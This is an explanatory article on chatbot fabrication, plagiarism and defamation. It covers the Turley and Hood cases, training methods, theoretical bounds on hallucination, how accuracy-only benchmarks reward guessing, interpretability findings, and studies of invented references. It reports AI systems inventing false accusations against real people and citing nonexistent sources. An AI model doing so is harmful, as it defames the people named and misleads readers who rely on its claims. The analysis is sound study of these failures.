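# Can chatbots be trusted not to fabricate evidence, plagiarise or defame?

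## What fabrication, plagiarism and defamation by a chatbot are

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written questions and requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and its competitors run on large language models, which developers train on huge collections of text to predict the next piece of text. People use chatbots to look things up, summarise documents and draft prose. The drafts sometimes contain fabrication, plagiarism or defamation, any of which could end a journalist's career. Fabrication, which many writers call hallucination, is presenting as real a fact, source, quotation or result that does not exist. Plagiarism is reproducing other people's words or ideas without credit. Defamation is making a false statement of fact that harms the reputation of an identifiable person or company.

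The public argument began in 2023. In April the American law professor Jonathan Turley learned that ChatGPT had made up a story about him harassing a student on a trip that never took place. The same week, Fortune (2023) reported that the Australian mayor Brian Hood was considering a lawsuit because ChatGPT had named him as one of the guilty in a bribery case in which he was the whistleblower. Coker recounts in *Can Artificial Intelligence Platforms be Held Liable for Defamation?* that in May a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint and received invented allegations against Mark Walters, who was not a party to the case. In June a lawyer in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* had to explain why he had relied on court decisions that did not exist; he "did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases" (quoted in New Law Journal, 2023).

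### How a chatbot produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a training sentence without its last word: "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's completions are close to random. The training software makes small changes to the model's weights, the numbers from which it computes its predictions, and after a great many sentences the model predicts "right", "around" and "back" as likely endings. To answer a user, the program computes which tokens are likely to come next, picks one with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore produce different answers.

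This first stage, pretraining, does not check whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that the training text does not label each statement as true or false. OpenAI filters out spam, hate speech and some other kinds of material, but such filters remove documents by type and do not test their claims.

Developers then train the model further so that it answers questions instead of continuing text. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book (Verma, 2026), divides this training by who or what does the judging. Developers first give the model examples of good answers, from which it learns the form of a reply. Then, in preference tuning, people compare answers and developers fit the model to those preferences. Finally, a program may reward the model, for instance after running a unit test on its code or comparing its answer with a known one.

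Human reviewers could in principle catch falsehoods. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, describes reviewers who score factual accuracy, informativeness and coherence. But reviewers see only a sample. OpenAI explained in *How should AI systems behave* that the model generalises from their ratings to users' later questions, which no reviewer has seen. A reviewer who does not look up a citation can judge only whether it looks right, and appearance affects ratings. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it admitted that its trainers preferred longer answers that seemed more comprehensive.

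Automatic checks are stricter, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) they exist mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) likewise limits the method to tasks with a verifier and labelled answers. No such check exists for a claim that a professor once took students to Alaska. For open-ended questions, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model uses to score answers, so the reward is only as good as that model's judgement.

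Credit and reputation get even less attention. The weights don't record who wrote which sentence, so the prediction itself doesn't mark a familiar passage as somebody's work. A person's name is likewise a sequence of tokens like any other. OpenAI removes duplicate documents from its training data to reduce repetition, and it trains its models to refuse requests for private information about individuals. Those steps probably reduce some bad outputs, but neither checks an answer against the facts, and a false story about someone is not private information.

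Many chatbots can also search the web and answer from the pages they find, which engineers call retrieval. This gives the reader something to check, but the model still composes the answer by prediction and can combine real pages wrongly. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because a Bing search that used ChatGPT confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The technical paper *Why language models hallucinate*, which shares its title with OpenAI's article, extends its analysis of errors to models that search.

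### Fabrication

Fabrication has a narrow meaning in research ethics. The US government's rule on research misconduct, in the Federal Register (2024), defines it as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". A finding of misconduct also requires that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error does not count. A chatbot's output can fit the definition of fabrication, but the requirement about intent applies to people. The rule defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk, so a researcher who reports a chatbot's figures without checking them may be found reckless even if the chatbot made them up.

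With chatbots, fabrication covers sources as well as data. The clearest case is a reference to an article, book or court decision that does not exist. Proving that a source does not exist takes some work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no matching publication and the reference contained demonstrably false details. It did not count a reference as hallucinated just because the author or venue was missing.

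A chatbot can also cite a real source but get its details wrong. Titles tend to be the most accurate detail and DOIs (the permanent codes that identify publications) the least, according to the research reviewed in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026). *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, classes such errors as hallucinations, including a wrong journal or conference, a publication year that the gap between preprint and final version cannot explain, and a DOI that is invalid or belongs to another work. Under the stricter test in *Testing Our Foundations*, a reference with a wrong year but a traceable original would not count as a hallucination. Two audits of the same bibliography could therefore report quite different rates, so readers should check the definitions before comparing them.

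A miscitation is harder to spot because the source exists and the reference is correct. The error is that the source does not support the sentence citing it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sorted such errors into eight named types and a ninth for the remainder. A reader can catch some of them by comparing the wording, such as when a source gives 30% and the citing text gives 50%, or when a positive finding turns negative. To catch others, the reader has to understand the source, such as when a finding about Twitter becomes a claim about all social media, or when the source supports only half of the sentence.

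People often make these mistakes too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical papers that estimated a total quotation error rate of 25.4% and a major error rate of 11.9%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 6.7% to more than 80%, so the average is uncertain, but even the lowest rate is not small. A chatbot's miscitation rate is hard to interpret without the human rate for comparison.

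The last kind is invented facts, data or results, such as an experiment nobody ran, a statistic nobody measured or a remark nobody made. These may come without a reference, in which case the reader must check independently whether they are true.

### Plagiarism

The same federal rule defines plagiarism as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. This includes exact and nearly word-for-word copying, but not stock phrases that describe a common method.

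Lee, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, looked for three kinds of plagiarism in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found all of them. In one case, the model copied a columnist's biographical note word for word from the news site Breitbart. Their example of paraphrase comes from a version they trained further on Covid-19 research. It produced a sentence about heart disease, diabetes and hypertension as risk factors that closely followed the meaning of a training passage but left out the passage's five references. Their example of an uncredited idea comes from a version trained on patents, which described a system for choosing advertisements based on a user's behaviour. A patent claim in the training data had the same core idea, in mostly different words.

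The further a copy moves from the original wording, the harder it is to find. On a labelled test set, the researchers' software caught 87% of word-for-word cases, 79% of paraphrases and 30% of borrowed ideas. This method therefore undercounts plagiarism, especially of ideas.

Training can make a passage so probable that a model outputs it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. The Breitbart note is an example. OpenAI maintains that its models keep no copies of their training data and that ChatGPT does not "copy and paste". That is a fair description of the weights, which are numbers rather than stored articles, but a model can still reproduce a memorised passage. Someone who puts their own name to a chatbot's text may therefore plagiarise a source they do not know about and so cannot credit.

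Plagiarism is different from copyright infringement, though people often confuse them. No US statute forbids plagiarism; professional and academic communities police it through their own norms and sanctions (Authors Alliance, 2020). Infringement means using a protected work without permission or a legal exemption, and federal courts decide infringement cases (BYU, *Plagiarism and Copyright Infringement*). Someone who claims to have written *Hamlet* plagiarises but does not infringe copyright, because the play is in the public domain (Plagiarism Today, *The Difference Between Copyright Infringement and Plagiarism*). Copyright Alliance's *The Difference Between Plagiarism and Copyright Infringement* describes a student who correctly names the author and the book but copies the whole text without permission, which is probably infringement but not plagiarism.

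A chatbot that links to its source avoids plagiarism but may still infringe copyright. Copyright generally does not protect ideas or facts, so we will learn little from copyright lawsuits about how often chatbots pass on other people's ideas without credit.

### Defamation

The details of defamation law vary by country and, in the United States, by state. According to EFF's *Defamation*, US law usually requires that the publisher communicated a false and defamatory statement about someone to a third person, had no legal privilege to do so, and was at least negligent. The claimant must also show a resulting loss, unless the statement is of a kind that is actionable without one. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the statement must lower the person in others' esteem, cause people to shun them or damage their business, so an insult alone is not enough.

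In the United States, how much fault a claimant must prove depends on who they are. Public figures must show "actual malice", a misleading term that means a knowing or reckless falsehood, as the law professor Eugene Volokh explained to Lawfare. Negligence might be enough for a private person who can prove a loss. In England and Wales, the *Defamation Act 2013* requires the claimant to show that the statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. The defendant has a defence if they can prove the statement is true.

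Turley's case shows that a chatbot can invent an accusation. Volokh asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors was a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. In the fourth example, which Turley (2023) reprints in *Defamed by ChatGPT*, a former student had accused Turley, described as a Georgetown University professor, of sexual harassment on a law school trip to Alaska. ChatGPT quoted a *Washington Post* article of 21 March 2018 that did not exist. Turley had never taught at Georgetown or taken students on a trip anywhere, and nobody had accused him of harassment; ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* reported the same facts. Two other professors on the list also appear to have been innocent. When *Washington Post* reporters looked into the story, they found that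 Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the claim about Turley.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why ChatGPT Output Could Be Libelous*, Volokh rejected the objection that a next-word predictor can't defame anyone because it makes no factual claims. He argued that courts ask whether a statement would reasonably appear to assert a fact, and that OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as a source of facts, even citing its bar exam scores. He seems right on this point, since the Turley reply had a date, a newspaper and a quotation, and a reader would take it as a report. Fault is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a model has no state of mind for a court to examine. The law professor RonNell Andersen Jones told Columbia Journalism Review that the challenge is therefore to shift the focus to the mental state of the model's creators.

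### Why one remedy does not serve for all three

Fabricated text has too little basis in any source, as did the accusation against Turley. Plagiarised text follows a source too closely without crediting it. Measures against one problem can fail to prevent the other or even make it worse. If developers push a model to keep to the wording of the pages it retrieves, it will probably invent less and copy more. A filter that blocks long matches with published text has no effect on an invented court case, which matches no published text. A model that responds "I don't know" when it lacks an answer will invent less, but it may still reproduce a memorised passage.

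Defamation does not fit neatly under either fabrication or plagiarism. ChatGPT gave Hood the wrong role in a real bribery case, and both men named Battle were real. A chatbot can also turn an allegation in a genuine article into a conviction. Crediting the source, which would prevent plagiarism, does not prevent defamation. New Law Journal explains that under the "repetition rule" in English law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement publishes it afresh and does not avoid liability by attributing it to someone else.

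Blocking a name is cruder. By late 2024 ChatGPT was breaking off when users asked about Turley, as 404 Media reported. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that he had been defamed and then deleted. Such a block can stop false statements about one man, but it also stops true ones and protects nobody else.

### Trust in what?

Whether one can trust a chatbot depends on what about it is being trusted. It might be the output, in which case trust means believing that this answer, or most answers of this kind, are correct, properly credited and fair to the people they mention. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why ChatGPT raises issues of trust* made an early argument against such trust. It argued that reporters and scholars earn authority by how they produce their sentences, while a chatbot's sentences rest only on statistics about words. It also claimed that nobody can verify such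 output. That does not follow, because a claim can be checked however it was produced, and people established without much difficulty that the Turley story was false.

Trusting the company is different from trusting its chatbot. A firm can be candid about its product's faults and quick to correct them while the product continues to make things up. OpenAI warns users in *What is ChatGPT* that the program will occasionally invent facts. Volokh noted that the company also advertises the program's exam results. Someone who trusts OpenAI has reason to believe both messages, but still does not know whether a particular answer contains invented facts.

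The third possibility is to trust a procedure in which the chatbot drafts and a person checks the draft against a source that does not depend on the model. English courts already expect a defendant who pleads that publication was in the public interest to have made reasonable enquiries, so it matters what a user did before repeating a chatbot's claim. The check has to suit the failure. A search of the *Washington Post*'s archive was enough to discredit the Turley story. A search on Hood would have confirmed that there was a bribery case, but the person checking would have had to read further to learn which side of it he was on.

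## Why language models invent facts

Bad training data, which people often blame for invented facts, is only part of the cause. A model trained on the web repeats some of its many errors, but nobody had accused Jonathan Turley of harassing a student in Alaska before ChatGPT did, so the model did not copy that story. Theoretical work since 2023 shows that a language model would produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true. The same researchers have proposed why later training leaves some of these falsehoods in place, and others have looked inside models for the mechanism.

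### Facts that follow no rule

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A systematic fact, such as which of two numbers is larger, follows from a rule that a model can learn from other examples. An arbitrary fact cannot be inferred from anything else in the training text. The paper's example is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but a program that composes whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write something false, because false sentences about people's lunches far outnumber true ones.

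The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if it gives each kind of statement the same probability that kind has in real text. People keep writing about lunches and birthdays that the training text never mentioned, so a calibrated model must give some probability to statements it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones. This does no harm when the model only predicts other people's sentences, but a model that writes its own will sometimes produce these unseen statements, and some of them will be fabrications.

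### Judging whether a statement is valid

In September 2025 Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang generalised this result in OpenAI's technical paper. They compared writing true statements with an easier task, Is-It-Valid, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid or an error. Half of the test items are valid statements, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in the training text. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones.

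Any language model can be made to take this test. If there are |E| plausible errors, count the model as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The theorem then says:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. For most arbitrary facts, |V| is tiny compared with |E|, so that term hardly matters. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model's output and the training text in the share made up of statements that the model rates above the threshold.

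When someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model with no information about it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and the other 364 are wrong. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the model labels every date an error, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the error rate on the test is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula gives 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model actually states a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

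A model that always outputs "I don't know" has a false-output rate of zero, because the theorem counts that answer as valid. It still fails half of the test, because it gives the right date no probability. But if the training text always supplies a date, the model's only output never appears there. So δ is 1, the right-hand side falls below zero, and the theorem doesn't imply that the model makes any errors. A model can therefore avoid all errors, but only by departing from the statistics of its training text.

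The factor of two arises because false statements make up only half of the test. A false statement that the model rates too highly therefore has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model produces it with probability greater than 1/|E|.

Pretraining should keep δ small. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training is designed to find such improvements. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. However, those measurements used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from free writing.

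### Facts that appear only once

The theorem does not predict how often a model will fail the test. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and Vempala had earlier estimated that the rate of fabrication should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Their estimate uses a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a collection appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays encountered next will belong to people not yet in the collection.

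Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday is mentioned nowhere else, so the once-seen share is 20%. The 2025 version of the theorem subtracts 2/364, about half a percentage point, because a guess is occasionally right. It then subtracts 1.5 points for sampling error, and δ, which is small for a well-calibrated model. Such a pretrained model should give false birthdays at least 18% of the time, if users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. The same theorem shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the lower bound is nearly as high as it could be. The bound is much weaker for small collections, because with only a million statements the allowance for sampling error would be 12 points.

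Einstein's birthday appears many times on the web, and models seldom get it wrong, but a private person's birthday may appear only in an obituary. If the theory is right, models are most likely to invent details about the lives of people whom the web rarely mentions, at least before any further training.

This is a weak explanation for invented references, which have caused the most trouble. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and indexes copy them, so most references appear many times. Kalai and Vempala therefore saw no statistical reason for models to invent them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model itself may be at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

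Counting letters is a clearer case of a poor model. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model failed because it processes the word as tokens rather than letters, not because a fact was missing from its training text. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted correctly. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) also attributes hallucination to storage, deriving it from the most economical use of limited memory. If storage is to blame for invented references, better models and database lookups should reduce them. But neither a larger model nor a better design can recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

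### Why later training does not remove the guesses

These bounds apply to pretrained models. Developers then train chatbots further, and OpenAI's paper accepts that this reduces fabrication. It attributes the remaining fabrication to the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A student taking such an exam should never leave a blank, because even a wild guess might score.

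Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to mark answers out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while an answer judged fair despite containing invented facts could score 5 or 6.

Their remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score of a guess is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. A guess with a 70% chance of being right then loses 0.2 points on average, a guess with an 80% chance gains 0.2, and at 75% it makes no difference. (The 2025 paper misprints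 this penalty as 2; the *Nature* version has 3.)

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Average score of a guess that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The newer part of the proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question so the model can respond to it. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They tested four leading models with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard looked harmful. Gemini 3 Pro made fewer errors with it, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. When the question stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers they tried. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they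 would have done better by never answering.

A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows that instructions can greatly change how often a model gives wrong answers. Given only the questions, o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most of them. When the researchers told the models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

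The same model can therefore invent a little or a lot, depending on what the user asks of it. This is good evidence that guessing responds to incentives, but weaker evidence that benchmarks cause the guessing in everyday use, because nobody in this experiment trained models under different scoring rules. Users also rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may do worse when it isn't.

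### The familiar-name mechanism

Statistical methods can predict how often a model will go wrong, but they don't show what happens inside it on a given question. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined these internal processes in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. The researchers broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity into "features", patterns that respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthen or suppress others.

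The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name. When they had it continue a sentence, as it would after pretraining, it supplied "pickleball". When they put the question to the chatbot, it replied that it could find no definite record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this refusal. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for known people suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". Artificially strengthening the known-person features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport.

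The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a famous paper, but Karpathy was not one of its authors. The model declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the known-person features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined for him too. Recognising the name had apparently been enough to switch off the refusal. The Turley story might have a similar origin, since he is a prominent commentator, but this is a guess because Anthropic traced only its own model.

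Anthropic's researchers were cautious about how much they had explained. They had to push the features much harder than the model does by itself to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. However, *Do I Know This Entity?* provides independent support for the general idea. It identified internal signals for known and unknown people and things, and found that changing these signals could make a model refuse questions about known ones or invent details about unknown ones.

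*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. Before a model produced the first word of its answer, its internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, the models declined twice and hedged once. So a model can carry a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. Developers probably have to train a model to refuse in the way that Anthropic found.

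Familiarity was also a poor guide to accuracy. Under strict marking, the largest model answered correctly every time for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest for none. Small models often identified the person correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won, so a reader who checked only the opening of the answer would miss the error.

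Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, revise the account further. They tested ten models from five families on questions with no definite answer and questions about documents that lacked the needed information. Before each reply, they compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a refusal. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The push towards answering built up in the early layers, and the push towards abstaining came in later layers and was often too weak to reverse it.

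That is nearly the opposite of a model refusing by default until a familiar name switches the refusal off. Both findings may be right, because the studies used different models and Nguyen and colleagues did not focus on unfamiliar names. But the familiar-name mechanism now looks like one of several causes of error.

It is also unclear how easily researchers can strengthen a model's tendency to abstain by altering its internal workings. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that they can suppress abstention as easily as induce it. But in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, amplifying the parts that promote answering almost eliminated needless refusals, while amplifying the parts that promote abstaining barely reduced unsupported answers. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts* also points out that a model that declines whenever a name is unfamiliar will decline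 more questions about obscure people and places, including some it could have answered correctly.

### Is fabrication inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models. It describes a formal world in which a "truth function" gives the correct output for every input, and defines hallucination as any mismatch between that function and the model. It assumes that the function and the model are both computable, meaning a computer program could carry them out. No model can learn every computable function, so every model will hallucinate somewhere if people use it as a general problem solver.

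The proof is essentially a diagonal argument. We can number all the models and define a truth function that disagrees with the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about something. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by reasoning more carefully, and needs outside help from retrieval or from people.

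OpenAI's paper gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program could use a calculator for arithmetic, answer a fixed list of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and output "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood. Kalai and Vempala had also warned readers not to take their theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable, since it covers only calibrated models.

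The counterexample does not refute the proof, because the two sides define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the truth function has an answer, so by their definition the little program hallucinates almost all the time. OpenAI counts it as a valid response. OpenAI's definition is more useful for anyone worried about fake court cases or false accusations, since a refusal contains neither. But the little program is not very useful, because it can answer hardly anything.

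Xu and colleagues' theorem also does not establish how often a model goes wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that a model may be bound to fail on some inputs and still fail too rarely to matter. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) defends inevitability on a different assumption, that users may ask about a world without limits, which no training text can cover. That assumption is closer to how people use chatbots. But it explains only why a model would meet questions it cannot answer, and the model can still decline to answer them.

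*Innovation* (2026) criticises Kalai and Vempala's framework for having no notion of truth in the ordinary sense. A statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the body of documents from which the training text is drawn, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces something that Wikipedia does not contain. The model would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement from elsewhere, but not if it copied a libel from a Wikipedia page. OpenAI's version separates valid statements from errors directly, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Neither version is therefore much help in understanding a chatbot that repeats someone else's false accusation.

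The bound itself has held up better. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the link between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* was still building on it in November 2026.

The theory also treats all errors alike. A wrong birthday and an invented crime each count as one error, and so does a long biography whether it contains one falsehood or ten. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, but under their scoring rule the examiner sets the penalty. A chatbot that invents an accusation against a real person would deserve a far higher penalty than one that invents a date, but the theory does not specify how much higher.

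### Answers based on retrieved documents

When a model answers from a document that supplies the facts, Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why it must make errors, because one could check each output against the document and discard those it does not support. They add that models still invent details in this setting, even when users tell them to keep to the document.

The remedy requires a reliable way to judge whether a document supports a sentence. This is easy when the two give different numbers, but harder when only someone who understands the source would notice the miscitation.

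OpenAI's paper adds that search does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing. Two of the three question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used reproduce this situation by giving the model a text that does not contain the answer. Every model they tested leaned towards answering some of those questions.

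## Tests of how often models invent facts and references

If models guess most on topics that their training text barely covers, as the theory predicts, the rate of invention should depend heavily on the question. Tests since 2023 are consistent with this, with rates of invented references ranging from 0% to 98%. A single figure for "how often chatbots hallucinate" therefore means little unless one knows the task, the model and whether it could search the web.

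### Asking for references and looking them up

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year American composition courses. They then searched catalogues, databases and publishers' websites for all 636 works that the papers cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Both models invented 70% of the book chapters they cited. Nearly all the invented articles were attributed to real journals, so recognising the journal would not have helped a reader spot them. GPT-4 also made substantive errors in 24% of its references to real works.

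Chatbots did worse on a harder task in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 11 published reviews of trials on shoulder tendon problems and asked chatbots to find trials that met the same criteria. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 39.6% of its 139 references, GPT-4 28.6% of 119 and Google's Bard 91.4% of 104. The researchers counted a reference as hallucinated if any two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so a garbled reference to a real paper could count. GPT-4 found only about 14% of the trials in the original reviews, and fewer than half of its real references were randomised trials, although the prompt had asked only for those.

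Newer models have done better on some tasks. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* put questions based on orthopaedic surgeons' guidelines to the default version of ChatGPT-5, which gave 2,736 references. Of these, 195 (7.1%) were invented, and fewer than half were correct in every detail. Only 8% of the queries produced a list without a mistake. An earlier study of the older and smaller ChatGPT-4o mini had reported that 7.9% of references were invented on a related task. The two studies used different guidelines, prompts and browsing conditions, so they do not show whether the newer model was better.

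The broadest recent test is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. They then looked up each title in four indexes. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that none of the indexes contained. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Many of the models were old or small, but the five released in 2026 still invented 35.3% of their references.

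Part of the gap between 7% and 35% probably comes from the task. A model writing a general answer can cite papers it knows well, while the models Topaz and colleagues tested had to find a paper for one particular sentence. The choice of passages may also have raised the rate, because in 50 of the 69 the reference they removed was a known fabrication from the published literature, and some of those sentences may have no suitable real paper. The researchers checked that uneven sampling had not distorted their results, but that check kept the same mix of passages.

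The test also found that models often got the authors wrong when they cited real papers. References that named a real paper and gave a working identifier had the right journal 97% of the time and the right year 96% of the time, but the right author list only 52% of the time. Typically the model gave the correct first author and made up the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (78% and 77% of responses), but Opus named the authors correctly in 79% of those references and Sonnet in 29%. The best of the 26 models got everything right in 54.6% of its responses.

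Two other multi-model tests found similarly wide ranges in the rates of invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports rates from 11.4% to 56.8% for ten commercial models across four academic fields. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science and found rates from 14% to 95%. When it repeated its requests, real references came back more consistently than invented ones for all 13 models. GPT-5, for example, had a consistency score of 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones. Topaz and colleagues likewise found that models rarely reproduced the fake references already in print and usually made up new ones, so a blacklist of known fakes would catch few future ones.

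### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Kalai and Vempala doubted that rarity in the training text could explain most invented references, because indexes and CVs repeat the details of real papers. But some papers are repeated far more than others, and the experiments suggest that this affects how often models invent references.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared how often GPT-4o invented references on three mental disorders. They asked it for two literature reviews of each disorder, one general and one on digital treatments. It invented 6% of its references on major depression, which has a large literature, against 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. On binge eating disorder, the rate was 17% in the general review and 46% in the review of digital treatments. The study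 covered only six reviews and 176 references, so a single bad review could change these percentages a good deal, but the difference between depression and the other two disorders is large.

Across all six reviews, GPT-4o invented 35 references and made mistakes in 64 of the real ones. Together these make up 56% of the total, although the figure in the paper's abstract is nearly two-thirds. Most of the identifiers attached to invented references worked, but led to unrelated articles. Checking that a link opens is therefore a poor test unless the reader also compares the title.

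Two medical studies found very different rates of invented references for models named Grok 4. *Trust, truth and transparency* asked nine chatbots for information about surgery. Grok 4 and four others invented no references, while the older Grok 3 invented 34% of its references. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covered the narrow specialty of neurocritical care, where Grok-4 invented half of its references and a GPT model invented 27%. Topic may explain some of the difference, but the prompts also differed, so neither result should be quoted as the rate for Grok 4.

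### What web search changes

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash still invent references when search is switched on. The researchers gave each model the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference to each in BibTeX, a format that reference-management software uses. This is easier than finding a paper to support a claim, because the paper is already identified.

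Of the details, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing and only 1.8% were fabricated. The share of references with no error or omission was lower, at 50.9%, because each reference has up to nine details that can go wrong.

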